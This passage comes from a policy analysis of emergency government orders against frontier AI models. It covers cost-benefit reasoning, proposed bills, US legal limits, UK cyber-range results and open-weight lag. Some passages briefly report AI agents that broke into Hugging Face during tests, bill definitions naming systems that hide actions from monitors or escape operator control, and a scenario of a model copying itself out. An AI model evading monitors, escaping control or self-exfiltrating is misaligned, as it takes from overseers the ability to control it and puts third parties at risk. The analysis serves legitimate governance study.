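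*L* counts only the harm that the measure prevents. Suppose nine in ten attackers would switch to another model. Then *L* falls to $5 million, the expected benefit falls to $1 million, and the suspension loses $5 million a day. The argument over Fable 5 was partly about *L*. Officials stressed how dangerous the model was, while Anthropic replied that attackers could get the same help elsewhere, and both could have been right.

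The rule is a poor guide to catastrophes because it can depend on differences in probability that nobody can estimate in the time available. If *L* is $10 billion a day, a 0.1% chance of danger justifies the $6 million suspension, but a 0.01% chance doesn't.

### What a short test is worth

Suppose testers can check the warning in five days, using a test that catches 90% of real dangers but also flags 20% of harmless models. Out of 1,000 warnings like this one, 200 are right, and the test flags 180 of those models. The other 800 are wrong, and the test flags 160. A flag therefore raises *p* from 20% to 180/340, or 53%, and officials should keep the suspension. A clean result lowers *p* to 20/660, or 3%, and officials should lift the suspension, because 3% of $50 million is only $1.5 million.

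If the developer needs 30 days to fix a real flaw, the average net benefit per warning is:

- $120 million if officials suspend the chatbot for all 30 days without testing;
- $174 million if they test first and suspend only after a flag;
- $194 million if they suspend at once, test, and lift the suspension after a clean result.

Testing adds $74 million here, while the five-day head start adds only $20 million. If *p* had started at 10%, suspending the chatbot during the test would have lost $1 million a day. The test would still have been worth running, because a flag would have raised *p* to 33%.

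A false alarm costs *C* for every day it lasts. At $6 million a day, a mistaken suspension wastes $30 million if officials lift it after five days, $108 million after 18 days and $576 million after 96.

Some damage also lasts after an order is lifted. After the Fable 5 order, former Trump administration adviser Dean Ball said the strategy behind the administration's programme to promote exports of American AI no longer mattered to decision makers, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Suppose each suspension, however short, does $50 million of lasting damage to trust. Testing first is then worth $157 million on average, compared with $144 million for suspending at once, because officials who test first suspend in only 34% of cases. Being able to correct a mistake quickly is a good reason to act early only if lifting the measure ends most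 of the harm.

### How long the measures lasted

The table sorts the main cases by correction time.

| Measure | Response time | Correction time | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's block on Grok | About 2 weeks | 12 days | X promised safeguards |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | 2 days | 13 days | Officials gave a go-ahead |
| US letter on Fable 5 | 3 days | 18 days | Talks with Anthropic |
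| Indonesia's block on Grok | About 2 weeks | 22 days | X promised safeguards |
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | 11 days | 28 days | OpenAI made changes |
| US letter to Synopsys | No clear trigger | 34 days | Trade deal with China |
| US Affiliates Rule | No clear trigger | 42 days | Trade deal with China |
| US letter on Nvidia's H20 | 79 days | About 4 months | Trade deal with China |
| FCC ruling on AI voices | 18 days | Over 2 years 8 months | Still in force in October 2026 |
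| Italy's order against DeepSeek | 10 days | No lifting known | |
| California's suspension of Cruise | 22 days | Driverless service never resumed | |

Eight of these measures ended because officials reached agreements with a company or with China. None ended through a court, an appeal or an expiry date. Ending measures by negotiation favours companies that have something to offer and staff to send to the capital.

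Courts corrected some other measures, but slowly. A court overturned Italy's later fine on OpenAI 501 days after the authority imposed it. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that a federal judge found the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic to be an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, yet the two sides were still litigating over the label in July.

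### Three proposals for emergency orders

The Fable 5 order led to several proposals for limiting future orders. *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026), from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposes published criteria, a written finding, notice to Congress within 48 hours, a 30-day expiry, an appeals process, and separate agencies for testing and restricting models.

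Members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills on 23 July, each with sponsors from both parties. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model. The AI Kill Switch Act would give that power to the Homeland Security Secretary and require developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two committees that day.

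| | Atlantic Council | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for an order | Broad, ongoing harm | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| Expiry | 30 days | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final | None |
| Congress gets | The finding, within 48 hours | Each order | A report, with no deadline |
| Appeal | Yes, details left open | Fast hearing, then a court | Petition to the same Secretary, then a court |

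Rozenshtein points out that, a few days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, along with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

### How much delay each safeguard adds

Published criteria don't delay an order, because officials write them beforehand. But the Atlantic Council also wants the criteria to set a notice period before an order takes effect, which would add delay. In the example above, two days' notice would allow $100 million of harm if the danger were real. The FRONTIER Act handles this better by giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too immediate to allow it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

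A written finding should take only a few hours, since officials who can draft a letter threatening criminal penalties in an afternoon can also write two pages explaining why. The legal threshold matters much more than the paperwork. If officials must find "ongoing harm", they can't act until people are being hurt. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. Its incidents include a system that hides its actions from monitors, escapes its operator's control, or unintentionally causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage, but not somebody else's discovery of a jailbreak. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) complains that it remains unclear when a shutdown is justified, and this complaint applies to all three proposals.

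The FRONTIER Act allows action on an impending danger only if the potential harm is severe, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. If the danger is that a model helps someone make a weapon, the help must also be "not otherwise publicly available". Officials would therefore have had to answer Anthropic's argument that weaker models could give the same help. The bill would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, although the Commerce Department could still say that an export letter was about something else, such as foreign military intelligence.

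*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) requires that, before making a finding, the Secretary apply any relevant testing methods he has published. This could backfire, because a Secretary can avoid that step by publishing no methods.

Notifying Congress after an order is issued adds no delay. It would have helped in June, when four House members had to write to request the evidence and apparently got no public answer. Notice alone wouldn't let Congress lift the order. The Center for American Progress wants lawmakers to consider a power to override such orders.

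Expiry adds no delay either, but a 30-day limit would have changed less than its supporters suggest, because the five AI services in the table that came back all returned within 28 days. The limit would have mattered more for the chip controls, which officials would have had to justify again before trading them away. The Atlantic Council would allow renewal only with new evidence, which is a mistake because a danger can persist without producing any. The FRONTIER Act calls for a new finding, which could rest on the old evidence if it still holds.

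An appeal causes no delay if the order stays in force while the appeal is decided. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives a developer 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and gives the Secretary five days to answer, so the developer would know the outcome within a week.

Splitting testing from enforcement could delay action by weeks. The Atlantic Council proposes letting BIS, the export-control office, restrict a model only after CAISI, the government's testing body, issues a written finding. CAISI needed 22 days to assess the Chinese model GLM-5.2, though reproducing a single jailbreak should be much quicker. The FRONTIER Act relies partly on licensed private verifiers, who would have up to 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk. In June, the process took one day from Amazon's call to the letter. A sensible compromise would let officials suspend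 a model at once but require the testers' finding within about a week to extend the suspension.

CAISI and BIS are also both part of the Commerce Department, so the same Secretary would oversee both halves of the split. Developers may stop telling CAISI about weaknesses if disclosing them can lead to a ban. The Atlantic Council therefore says the thresholds for review should not depend on what companies volunteer.

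### Two older emergency regimes

American aviation law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground a pilot or an airline immediately by emergency order. The pilot or airline then has 48 hours to petition the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, which has five days to decide whether there is an emergency. If the Board finds no emergency, the order stops applying during the ordinary appeal, which the Board must finish within 60 days.

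The AI Kill Switch Act sets the same 48-hour and five-day deadlines, but the petition goes to the Secretary who issued the order, and it counts as refused if the Secretary doesn't respond. Sending it to an independent body would add no delay. But a suitable body would be hard to find, because nobody has experience with frontier models comparable to the long experience that the Board's judges have with aviation cases.

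An expiry date does little when the person who wants the measure can renew it with a short notice. American sanctions law has this weakness, although the Atlantic Council recommends borrowing its written findings and notices to Congress. Most American sanctions depend on a declared national emergency, which lapses after a year under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran, which Jimmy Carter declared in November 1979, every year for more than four decades. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a resolution, which the president can veto.

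### What US law allows

Mark and Scher (2025, *Governing AI R&D*) think a requirement that developers get a licence to train or release a model could survive in American courts if Congress designs it carefully.

Freedom of speech is the first obstacle. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text people produce with a model, but probably not the weights. Where the First Amendment applies, a licence is a "prior restraint", a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken. Courts accept such licences with four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The FRONTIER Act has some version of each. The June letter applied no published standard, and the 2018 export-control law bars most of the usual court challenges. Still, Anthropic might have lost a free-speech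 case. Courts have often upheld limits on software because of what it does, and in 2008 one allowed a prosecution for exporting nuclear-reactor simulation software.

The second obstacle is legal authority. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher concluded that no agency had such permission to license AI models. Since 2024, courts have stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes they administer. Courts still consider whether an agency's reading has been consistent, which would count against the Commerce Department because it had long told cloud companies that remote access was not an export.

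Sanctions powers would not have solved the problem. According to Harvard Law Review, they cover some cloud services, but the statute protects "informational materials", and the company that sued over the Fable 5 order argued that this protection covers the model and its answers.

Slow procedure is the third obstacle, though it affects rules more than orders. By Mark and Scher's count, White House review of a major rule can take 90 days before publication and 90 more at the end, with 30 to 60 days of public comment in between. Getting approval for a standard form to collect information from companies can take 208 days, plus 60 for a final review. An agency can skip public comment for "good cause", but judges read that exception narrowly. One struck down the government's mask requirement for travellers during the COVID-19 pandemic partly because the agency had misused the exception. Mark and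 Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from most of these steps. An order to a single company normally doesn't go through them, so they mainly delay criteria that officials could write in advance.

The Constitution also requires fair procedure before the government takes away something valuable. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia couldn't suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver was likely to be at fault. But the Court has let officials act first when the public is in immediate danger, as in a 1908 case about diseased food in Chicago. A court would probably let the government suspend a dangerous model before a hearing, but Mark and Scher warn that it would want evidence of an impending emergency.

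A company could also complain that officials had singled it out. In 2000, the Supreme Court let a homeowner sue a village that had demanded a 33-foot strip of her land for a water connection but asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. Mark and Scher think such claims are very unlikely to succeed against AI regulators, but advise officials to record why they treated one developer differently. Such a record would have been useful in June, when the government restricted Anthropic's models but, according to Rozenshtein, reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities.

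### When secrecy is justified

There is a reasonable case for broad discretion. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes a fast, sweeping suspension as the conservative choice if officials believe a jailbreak gives foreigners dangerous abilities, because it stops access first and leaves the technical merits to be argued later. A finding that explained Amazon's jailbreak while it still worked would have taught it to attackers. Naming a suspected foreign user might have shown that user how American intelligence had identified them.

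These are good reasons to hide the technique and the intelligence source, but not the order's existence, its legal basis, the general kind of danger or the conditions for lifting it. Bloomberg published the June letter four days after Anthropic received it, with no known harm to security. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's published audit may leave out only what is reasonably necessary to protect things such as cyber-security or trade secrets, and must describe what kind of material is missing and why. Congress could apply the same rule to emergency orders and send the full finding to its intelligence committees, which routinely handle secrets.

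The need for secrecy also decreases once an attack technique is blocked. A description of Amazon's technique would probably have been much less useful to attackers after Anthropic blocked it, but the government still hasn't published the results of its own tests.

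## Test the mechanisms against a sudden capability jump

Most of the measures so far responded to a product that had already gone wrong, such as a chatbot that leaked data or a taxi that dragged a pedestrian. A capability jump, in which models improve so much and so quickly that existing safeguards or rules no longer fit, is harder to deal with because there may be no victim yet and the best evidence is usually on the developer's own servers. Such jumps are easiest to study in hacking, because the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested new models' hacking ability throughout 2026.

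### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

UK AISI measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. In April it used a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had just withheld from the public, was the first to finish it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

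The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network with a route the institute had planted for models to find. Mythos Preview couldn't finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves attacking industrial equipment. AISI reported that in May a newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

The institute then spent five months on a harder test, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and the institute planted no route into it. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The institute expected the test to last, but on 1 December it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it the first time it was used. The median times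 and costs below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | On general release | Runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

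The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its ranges before. Earlier models had mostly applied known techniques.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways. The institute tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't describe the versions the public can use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, as if an attacker were already inside the network. No security team was watching, so the test can't show whether a model would escape detection. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in.

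The institute still calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes every time may be able to do much more. It also thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

### How sudden the jump was

GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra, released 56 days later, solved it in every run that finished. A test that counts only completed attacks exaggerates how suddenly a model improves, because steady progress on single steps can cause a sudden jump in completed attacks. If an attack has 32 steps and one failure ends the attempt, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 3% of its attempts (0.9^32). At 99% per step, it completes about 72%.

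Tests with partial credit show a smaller but still large rise. Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges in one suite, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. Epoch AI, a research group, combined cyber benchmarks into a single index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

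The jump was real in its effects, because a network's owner cares whether an attack is completed. Officials who follow smoother measures should get some warning, but this year the warning has been too mild. Thesis9 notes that UK AISI has raised its forecasts several times and sees no evidence that progress is slowing.

### Four tests

A mechanism has to pass four tests to be useful against a jump like this:

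- Knowledge: someone outside the developer learns about the ability while there is still time to act.
- Reach: an authority has legal power over the model at its current stage, which may be training, internal use, sale as a service, or release as downloadable weights.
- Execution: the people who receive the order know how to do what it requires, and somebody can tell whether they have done it.
- Duration: the restriction holds long enough for defenders to make use of it.

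### Who finds out, and when

Twenty-seven days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" rating for the model. That would have been enough time for a government assessment like CAISI's 22-day study of GLM-5.2. But OpenAI chose to give this notice, and no US law required it to announce the finding that quickly.

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, a few days before its launch, and published the result two weeks after the launch, 89 days after GPT-6 Astra's general release. British officials probably knew earlier, because the NCSC published its own warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on the same day as AISI's result. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC wanted organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours.

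UK AISI can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, and Anthropic reportedly declined once in September. Outsiders know least about models that a developer keeps to itself. During OpenAI's own tests in July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, which noticed before OpenAI did. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported that some people saw this as a "warning shot". Outsiders would have had no such warning about an equally capable model that attacked nobody, except perhaps through the confidential summaries that California normally receives every three months.

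### What the law reaches at each stage

US officials have very little power over a model in training because, as Mark and Scher found, Congress has given no agency clear permission to license AI models. California can penalize a developer for breaking its own safety framework, so it could enforce a promise to pause training but couldn't order a pause the company hadn't promised. Export controls on chips affect who can train a frontier model abroad, but they don't restrict a model that already exists.

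The law reaches a little further once a developer starts using a model internally. The June letter about Fable 5 cut off Anthropic's foreign staff as well as its customers. But it didn't stop American staff from using the model, and an order that lets most of a company's researchers keep using a dangerous model wouldn't contain it for long.

Most of the fast mechanisms apply to models sold as a service. Privacy regulators, communications ministries and the US Commerce Department have each interrupted such a service, although the Commerce Department's claim to legal authority is doubtful.

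Once a developer has released a model's weights, no authority can retrieve the copies, so an authority with jurisdiction over the developer has to act before release. For the strongest open-weight models, which are Chinese, that authority is the Chinese government.

### Whether anyone can carry out the order

Existing instruments handle a sudden capability jump best, because fast orders usually require something simple. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in under five hours, and OpenAI began stopping its hacking tests on the day its alarm went off. An order fails if it requires something nobody knows how to do, such as the unbreakable safeguards that officials reportedly wanted for Fable 5.

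It is also hard to check that a developer has obeyed an order about training. Anyone can see that a public chatbot is offline, but outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts of what they stopped during their training pauses.

Orders and advice to defenders are harder to carry out. The NCSC's advice to patch within hours is sound, but organizations took a median of 43 days to completely fix the flaws on CISA's list in 2025.

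### How much time a restriction buys

Suppose officials restrict a model *d* days after its release. The restriction stops being useful when people can get the same ability somewhere else. Let *G* be the number of days until an open-weight model catches up, and *R* the number of days until another company sells an equally capable model that the order doesn't cover. The time bought is

min(*G*, *R*) − *d*

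Two recent estimates help with *G*. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI on 16 October 2026, compares open-weight models with closed ones in cyber-security. On 3 December Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, published *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which uses general benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. He calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

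The two estimates measure different things. A model can catch up on general benchmarks while still lagging at hacking, so Epoch AI's figure is the better guide to a cyber danger and Raschka's is the cautious one. The table assumes no rival company catches up first. Three months is counted as 91 days and six months as 183.

| Response time | A measure that took this long | Time bought, 3-month lag | Time bought, 6-month lag |
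|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Letter on Fable 5 | 88 days | 180 days |
| 11 days | Italy's order against ChatGPT | 80 days | 172 days |
| 22 days | CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, with an order the same day | 69 days | 161 days |
| 79 days | Letter on Nvidia's H20 chip | 12 days | 104 days |
| About 4 years | Average US rule in the 2009 audit | None | None |

Cutting the response time from 22 days to three saves 19 days, a modest part of the total in either column. A 79-day response uses up almost all of a three-month lag. So there is a good case for acting within a few weeks, but a much weaker one for acting within hours unless an attack is already under way.

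GPT-6 Astra went on general release on 3 September. If open-weight models lag by three months, one with similar abilities was due around 3 December, two days after UK AISI published its result. If they lag by six to seven months, one is due between early March and early April 2027, which would still leave governments three or four months to act.

*R* is often the smaller number. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes how OpenAI's model reached a similar level to Mythos Preview within weeks of Anthropic's decision to withhold its model. An order against one company therefore soon has to cover several.

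*G* is uncertain too. AISI found that the lag in cyber-security had narrowed since 2025, when its internal tests put it at 6 to 10 months, but warned that this didn't predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Attackers could also get around a restriction. The NCSC has seen them use "illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to other companies' models. But stopping a model before its launch may gain more time than the table suggests, because rivals can't train their own models on its answers.

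Whether the extra time is useful depends on what defenders need to do. Three months is enough for most organizations to install a patch. It would be almost useless for replacing the encryption covered by the December advisories, since US agencies have until 2030 to finish that.

### Nine instruments, four tests

| Instrument | Knowledge | Reach | Execution | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for government testers | Yes, if the developer submits the model | Voluntary, shortly before release | Easy | Up to 30 days in the US scheme |
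| Incident reports | Only after something has happened | California's cover unreleased models | Easy | No restriction |
| Advisories and patch deadlines | Once someone reports a flaw | Users of software; only US civilian agencies have to obey | Days for a patch, years for new encryption | Lasting, because the flaw is gone |
| Developer's safety framework | When the developer announces a result | Every stage up to release | Easy to order, hard to check | Until the company relaxes it or a rival catches up |
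| Takedown deadline | When somebody complains | Published content only | Easy | Short, because the model can make more |
| Suspension of a service | From users or the press | One country | Easy for a hosted service | Weeks in practice |
| Export controls on chips | Not needed for each model | Future training abroad | Easy for named products | Months or years, with smuggling |
| Export letter about a model | Needs a tip or a test | Hosted service and foreign staff; legally doubtful | Hours | 18 days in the only case; months at most |
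| Regulatory sandbox | Yes, for participants | Only firms that apply | Manageable for narrow tools | The term of the agreement |

No instrument passes all four tests. The most useful pair is early access, which lets officials learn about a model, and an export letter, which can stop its sale. The limited release of GPT-5.6 in June came close to combining them. Officials had seen the model beforehand, and OpenAI held it back on request just after the government used an export letter against Anthropic. The combination might work again for a closed American model whose developer cooperates. It would have very little effect on a model in training or a Chinese open-weight release.

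Unlike most of the other instruments, advisories and patches protect the targets of an attack, so they still help when attackers have downloaded the model. Chip controls are the only instrument in the table aimed at lengthening *G*. They work too slowly to respond to a particular jump, but they might affect how much time the other instruments have when the next jump comes.

### China's emergency plans

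China plans for AI disasters within its ordinary emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to watch for. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chinese law divides emergency management into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued a guide that applies these phases to generative AI. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and four levels of severity. It also recommends automatic monitoring of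 a model's inputs and outputs.

Zhang and colleagues argue that developers' safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, correspond to the first two phases, preparedness and monitoring. The developer prepares by choosing danger thresholds and safeguards in advance, and monitors by testing its models at set intervals. They recommend that China make such frameworks compulsory and require tests for catastrophic risk. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, already promised in December 2024 to test models before release. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have also published a model framework with "yellow lines" that require more protection and "red lines" that can stop further development or release.

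The similarity is real, but it is limited to preparation before an emergency. Using a fire-safety analogy, the authors say they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes. The framework's trigger also depends on the developer's own tests in both China and the United States.

China does have an advantage on the reach test. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Most Western governments rely on requests at that stage. But the Chinese assessment mainly checks political content, discrimination and reliability, and it is unclear how strictly it applies to a company that only posts a model's weights for download. If regulators added tests of hacking ability and applied the assessment to weights, it could do more to slow the spread of a dangerous open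 model than any measure available to the US or UK government.

### Who does what when prevention fails

Safety frameworks specify what a developer will do when a test result crosses a threshold. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha argues that hardly anyone has agreed what happens if the safeguards then fail. Even prevention that works 99% of the time will fail eventually, and the response involves developers, cloud companies, hospitals, power grids and several government agencies, none of which can direct all the others. Existing frameworks have no trigger for one of Mengesha's examples, a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but can't improve itself, so that nobody is sure how dangerous it is.

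Other fields have agreed on reporting deadlines and common terms in advance. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so officials in different countries don't have to argue about terms during an accident.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan listing what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans, check them for gaps and test them in drills. Companies with good plans might get easier access to public computing power or government contracts. A company could also put up a bond and lose it if it failed to act on its own trigger.

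The events of the afternoon of 12 June are a good argument for the registry. Officials and Anthropic had 90 minutes to work out over the phone how to respond to a narrow jailbreak. If both had filed plans, each would at least have known what the other expected. But they disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and a plan to pause access after "a serious jailbreak" would not have settled that. A bond has the same problem, since somebody has to decide whether the trigger was met.

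Mengesha also explains why companies may not volunteer. Everyone would benefit from a good plan, but a company that slows down puts itself at a disadvantage, and vague commitments leave companies more room to bargain with regulators. Uncertainty makes this worse, because AI developers don't know where the catastrophic thresholds lie. In laboratory games about climate change, players who didn't know where the threshold lay stopped contributing, even though they preferred to cooperate and understood the stakes.

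### Agreements and powers prepared in advance

The FCC and central bankers acted fast in a crisis because they already had powers and institutions, and Chatham House recommends preparing both for AI. Governments would draft agreements now and sign them when a crisis creates the political will. The drafts should settle the scope and main obligations, leave details adjustable, and rely on existing enforcement bodies. At home, governments would pass laws granting emergency powers that take effect automatically under set conditions. Officials could then quickly demand data from companies and temporarily restrict operations, with courts and public reporting as a check. Other proposals include formal crisis duties for bodies like UK AISI, teams of experts from allied countries, and "kill switches" in AI systems.

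Kill switches are the least urgent item under the four tests, because developers can already switch off a hosted model in an evening. The power to demand data is more valuable, since officials usually depend on what a developer chooses to tell them.

Automatic triggers would save the day or two that officials spend arguing, but somebody has to choose the trigger. Suppose a law had switched on emergency powers when a model first solved UK AISI's hardest range. The powers would have taken effect the first time the institute used Zero Energy. The trigger would then have been useless for judging the next model, because both Astra models already solve the range every time. A law that names a test therefore needs a quick way to replace it.

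An international agreement could help with duration, the test that national measures usually fail. If the United States and China both delayed the release of open-weight models above some level of hacking ability, *G* would grow for everyone. Wilkinson and colleagues think enforceable agreements of this kind are close to impossible now, because the US leads the industry and sees little reason to accept limits, and China can't accept inspections that would reveal its confidential weights. They expect progress only after a crisis. Drafting an agreement in advance is therefore reasonable, but it would probably come too late for the jump that caused the crisis.

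### Would resilience do more than speed?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of change in people and organizations will determine AI's effects more than the models' abilities will. They still call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They call societal resilience, society's capacity to absorb and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right, society has longer to adapt to a jump in a test score than the score suggests, and an emergency order matters less than better-run hospitals and networks.

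Recent attacks partly support them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining publicly available hacking software with cheap open models, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. No restriction on Astra would have stopped those attacks, but ordinary security work would have stopped many of them. Resilience also works regardless of which model an attacker uses, doesn't depend on a tip, and is worth having even if the warning is a false alarm.

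However, attackers are organizations too, and they seem to be changing faster than defenders. The NCSC saw the rise within about three months, while organizations were already falling behind in 2025 on fixing the flaws on CISA's list. A criminal group can adopt a new tool without a procurement process or fear of breaking a hospital's systems. Zero Energy also suggests that ordinary good practice has limits, since its designers followed much of it and two models still got through. The test had no human defenders, though. A team that watches the network may be the most important kind of resilience, and UK AISI hasn't tested that yet.

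Fast restrictions support resilience by giving defenders weeks or months to repair their systems. Without repairs, the same attack becomes possible again when an open model catches up, so a government that is good at emergency orders but bad at patching mostly postpones the harm. If nobody restricts a dangerous model, defenders have to finish their repairs before attackers learn to use it.

Money is the harder choice, because staff and budgets for one can't go to the other. In November the NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organizations exposed, and called for urgent investment. If open-weight models stay at most seven months behind closed ones, attackers in late 2028 will be able to download a model about as good as the best closed model of spring 2028, so an order against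 any model on sale today would make no difference to them.
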